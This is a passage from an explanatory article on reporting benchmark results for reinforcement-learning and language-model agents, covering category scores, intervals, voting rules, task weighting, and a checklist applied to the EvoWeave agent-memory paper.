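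| Sparse, short | 3 | 0.50, 0.40, 0.30 | 0.52, 0.45, 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.02 (−0.15 to 0.11) |
| Sparse, long | 3 | 0.20, 0.12, 0.10 | 0.38, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.26 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.01) |
| All, equal weight per task | 12 | | | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.04 to 0.04) |

The category intervals are adjusted for four comparisons, while the overall interval is an ordinary 95% interval. The intervals assume that scores have a standard deviation between runs of 0.1 on dense tasks and 0.2 on sparse ones.

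The report supports the claim that "adding the planner raised the score by 0.10 (0.04 to 0.16) on three dense-reward, short-horizon robot tasks." Three tasks are too few to show that the planner would help on others of this kind, so that is still a hypothesis.

The table does not support the claim that the planner hurts on sparse-reward, long-horizon tasks. That category has the largest gap, but its interval includes zero, and the two methods tie on one of the three tasks. More runs could show whether the planner hurts on these three tasks.

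Someone who saw only the bottom row might decide that the planner does nothing.

### What to report beside the average, or instead of it

In *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control*, Tomar and colleagues recommend the category claim in step 6. It helps readers with a new problem, who can look for the category that resembles it, but categories are small and their labels are open to dispute.

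Castro suggests looking at individual games and asking which ones improved, what they have in common, whether earlier papers found the same pattern, and whether it survives a change of settings. In the invented report, a researcher would ask why the planner made no difference on the last task when it seemed to hurt on the two before it. Researchers can find categories this way that nobody thought of in advance. They can also end up explaining noise, because a score for one game needs more runs than a score for a group.

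Agarwal and colleagues keep the average but make it more robust, with interquartile means, intervals and performance profiles. One reason is computing time, since five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. They also argue that tables of per-task means overwhelm readers when there are more than a few tasks. Their method doesn't require a whole benchmark, so the same tools work within a category that has enough runs.

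Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, doubt that most researchers can do enough runs to rank algorithms reliably. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small environments, about 334,000 times for each combination, which gave them nearly exact scores to check against. Then they drew 1,000 smaller evaluations of each size from those runs. They concluded that researchers shouldn't trust bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment, and that finding the best algorithm could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

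That is far more than Agarwal and colleagues needed for an average over 26 Atari games. Part of the difference is probably that Jordan and colleagues used a stricter test, which required the intervals for all eight algorithms to be correct at the same time. They also found that uncertainty fell as they added environments, so results for small categories are likely to be more uncertain.

Jordan and colleagues propose scientific testing instead, meaning controlled experiments on how an algorithm works. In one example, an agent explores a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 ten steps from the start and a reward of 10 seventeen steps away. They compared an exploration bonus with a method that restarts the agent in places it has rarely visited, measuring both the return from the start and how far the learned values in every square were from the best possible values.

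The restarts improved the agent's behaviour over a larger part of the grid, although no method came close to the best values. A leaderboard would show only the return. Jordan and colleagues found benchmark comparisons in 91% of 144 non-theoretical papers from NeurIPS 2022 and scientific tests in 35%. They would keep benchmarks as checks that an idea still works outside the controlled experiment. Controlled experiments are a good way to learn why a method works, but someone choosing a method for a particular job still needs a comparison on similar tasks.

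Aitchison and colleagues collected scores for 62 algorithms and used linear regression to find the five Atari games that best predicted the median score over all 57. These games, called Atari-5, are Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. Their prediction is usually within about 10% of the true median and takes less than a tenth of the computation. The choice of games matters a lot. Scores on the seven games in an early DQN paper explain 76% of the variation in the median, while scores on Name This Game alone explain 86%.

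An Atari-5 score can replace the 57-game median, but it is a poor measure of performance on sparse-reward games. No game in Atari-5 or the larger Atari-10 is in the sparse-reward group of the 2016 taxonomy. Aitchison and colleagues found that Atari-5 predicts scores on hard-exploration games poorly, and they recommend testing those games individually if performance on them matters.

Voting rules combine results across tasks without averaging scores. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) treats each task as a voter that ranks the methods, then combines the rankings with one of these rules. Scores don't need to be normalised, so tasks scored in game points and tasks scored by success rate can contribute to the same overall ranking. The evaluator decides how much each task counts.

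Different voting rules come with different guarantees:

- Under Copeland's rule, a method that beats every other method head to head always wins.
- Under the Borda count, which awards points for each place, a method that wins on each of two separate groups of tasks also wins on both groups together. Means give a similar guarantee, but medians don't.

No rule that picks a definite winner can guarantee both conditions. Lanctot and colleagues therefore favour maximal lotteries, which satisfy both by giving each method a probability.

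When each task counts as one vote for the agent that does better on it, the result doesn't reflect the size of each lead. The same is true of the consensus rankings of Atari agents. In the invented report, A wins the vote by seven tasks to four, with one tie, although the means are equal.

Designers of general-purpose methods such as MR.Q want one configuration that does well in every category, so the most informative number is the score in the worst category. A high mean isn't enough because it can hide a weak category. MR.Q, for example, lost to DreamerV3 on Atari.

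Evidence from learning on recorded data is mixed. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* identifies default settings that transfer well between datasets, which favours a general-purpose approach. But no algorithm dominated across its 114 datasets, and the paper introduces a tool that recommends an algorithm from a description of the dataset.

### When the average is the right summary

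An overall mean is appropriate when its weights match the work someone wants done. Suppose a company expects 60% of its robots' jobs to have dense reward and a short horizon, 20% to have dense reward and a long horizon, and 10% to be in each of the two sparse-reward categories. With these weights, A scores 0.66 and B scores 0.60 in the invented report, and the interval for A's lead is 0.02 to 0.09. If the company cares only about average performance and the 12 tasks resemble its jobs, it should choose A.

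Readers can apply their own category weights if a paper gives the formula for its overall score. *Memory Control Signals Emerge Before Action in Long Horizon Agents* (2026) gives this formula for a test of language-model agents. Coding counts for 31% of the overall score on the full set of 260 tasks and 25% on the pilot set of 40.

If one method leads in every category by more than the noise, the category weights don't change which method has the higher average. With four categories, a new method that is only as good as the old one will still lead in all four about one time in 16 by chance.

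Jordan and colleagues use a related safeguard for cases with no clear leader. They set the weights through a game in which one player picks an algorithm and the other picks the weights that make it look worst, so no algorithm can come first just because the weights suited it. These weights add noise. With 100 runs, the average interval was 0.18 wide, compared with 0.15 for equal weights, on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1.

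### A checklist for published claims

*EvoWeave* (Zhu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives language-model agents a memory of operations from earlier tasks, such as finding a contact or sending a message, and compares it with seven alternatives, using three language models and four benchmarks. The paper reports its results by category in unusual detail. Although this is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense, the same questions about reporting apply to it as to an Atari paper.

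| Question for the reader | *EvoWeave* |
|---|---|
| Which tasks does the claim cover? | Five named settings. EvoWeave has the highest mean in 16 of 21 comparisons, and the paper names exceptions. |
| What do the category labels measure? | Subject matter, such as the website or type of household job. They don't measure horizon or reward density. |
| Does every task belong to exactly one category? | Not on WebArena, where 48 of 812 tasks belong to none, or on AppWorld Challenge, where 417 tasks have 795 category memberships. |
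| Do the category scores add up to the headline score? | Yes on ScienceWorld. On WebArena they come out 1.23 to 1.69 points too high. |
| Did every method get equal tuning on separate tasks? | All methods that use memory had the same task order and an empty memory at the start. The listed thresholds are defaults that may differ from those in the actual runs, so the tuning is hard to judge. |
| How uncertain is the lead? | The paper gives standard deviations but no intervals for the leads, and it makes no claims of significance. |
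| Does the explanation have a controlled test? | Yes, on AppWorld. Adding connections between stored operations raised the score by 2.08 points. |

The mismatch on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, comes from the 48 tasks that span several sites. The headline score includes them, but the five categories cover only tasks on a single site. Weighting the category scores by task count therefore gives the average for 764 tasks instead of 812:

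category average − headline score = (48/812) × (single-site success − multi-site success)

A mismatch of 1.23 points means success was about 21 percentage points lower on the multi-site tasks, and a mismatch of 1.69 points means it was about 29 lower. Someone who read only the category scores would miss the hardest group in the benchmark. Zhu and colleagues explain the mismatch in an appendix, but a sixth row for multi-site tasks would have made it visible.

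They also point out that EvoWeave has the smallest drop on multi-site tasks with all three language models. The mismatch is at most 1.26 points for EvoWeave and at least 1.41 for every alternative. That difference could be as small as 2.5 percentage points of multi-site success, or about one task out of 48, so it is weak evidence that EvoWeave performs better on these tasks.

EvoWeave's main claim is better supported against agents without memory than against ReasoningBank, the best alternative on AppWorld. Averaged over the three language models, EvoWeave beats agents without memory by 6.99 points on AppWorld's normal tasks and 4.99 on its challenge tasks. Its lead over ReasoningBank is 2.01 and 1.66 points, while the standard deviations of EvoWeave's scores on these tasks range from 2.1 to 4.6.
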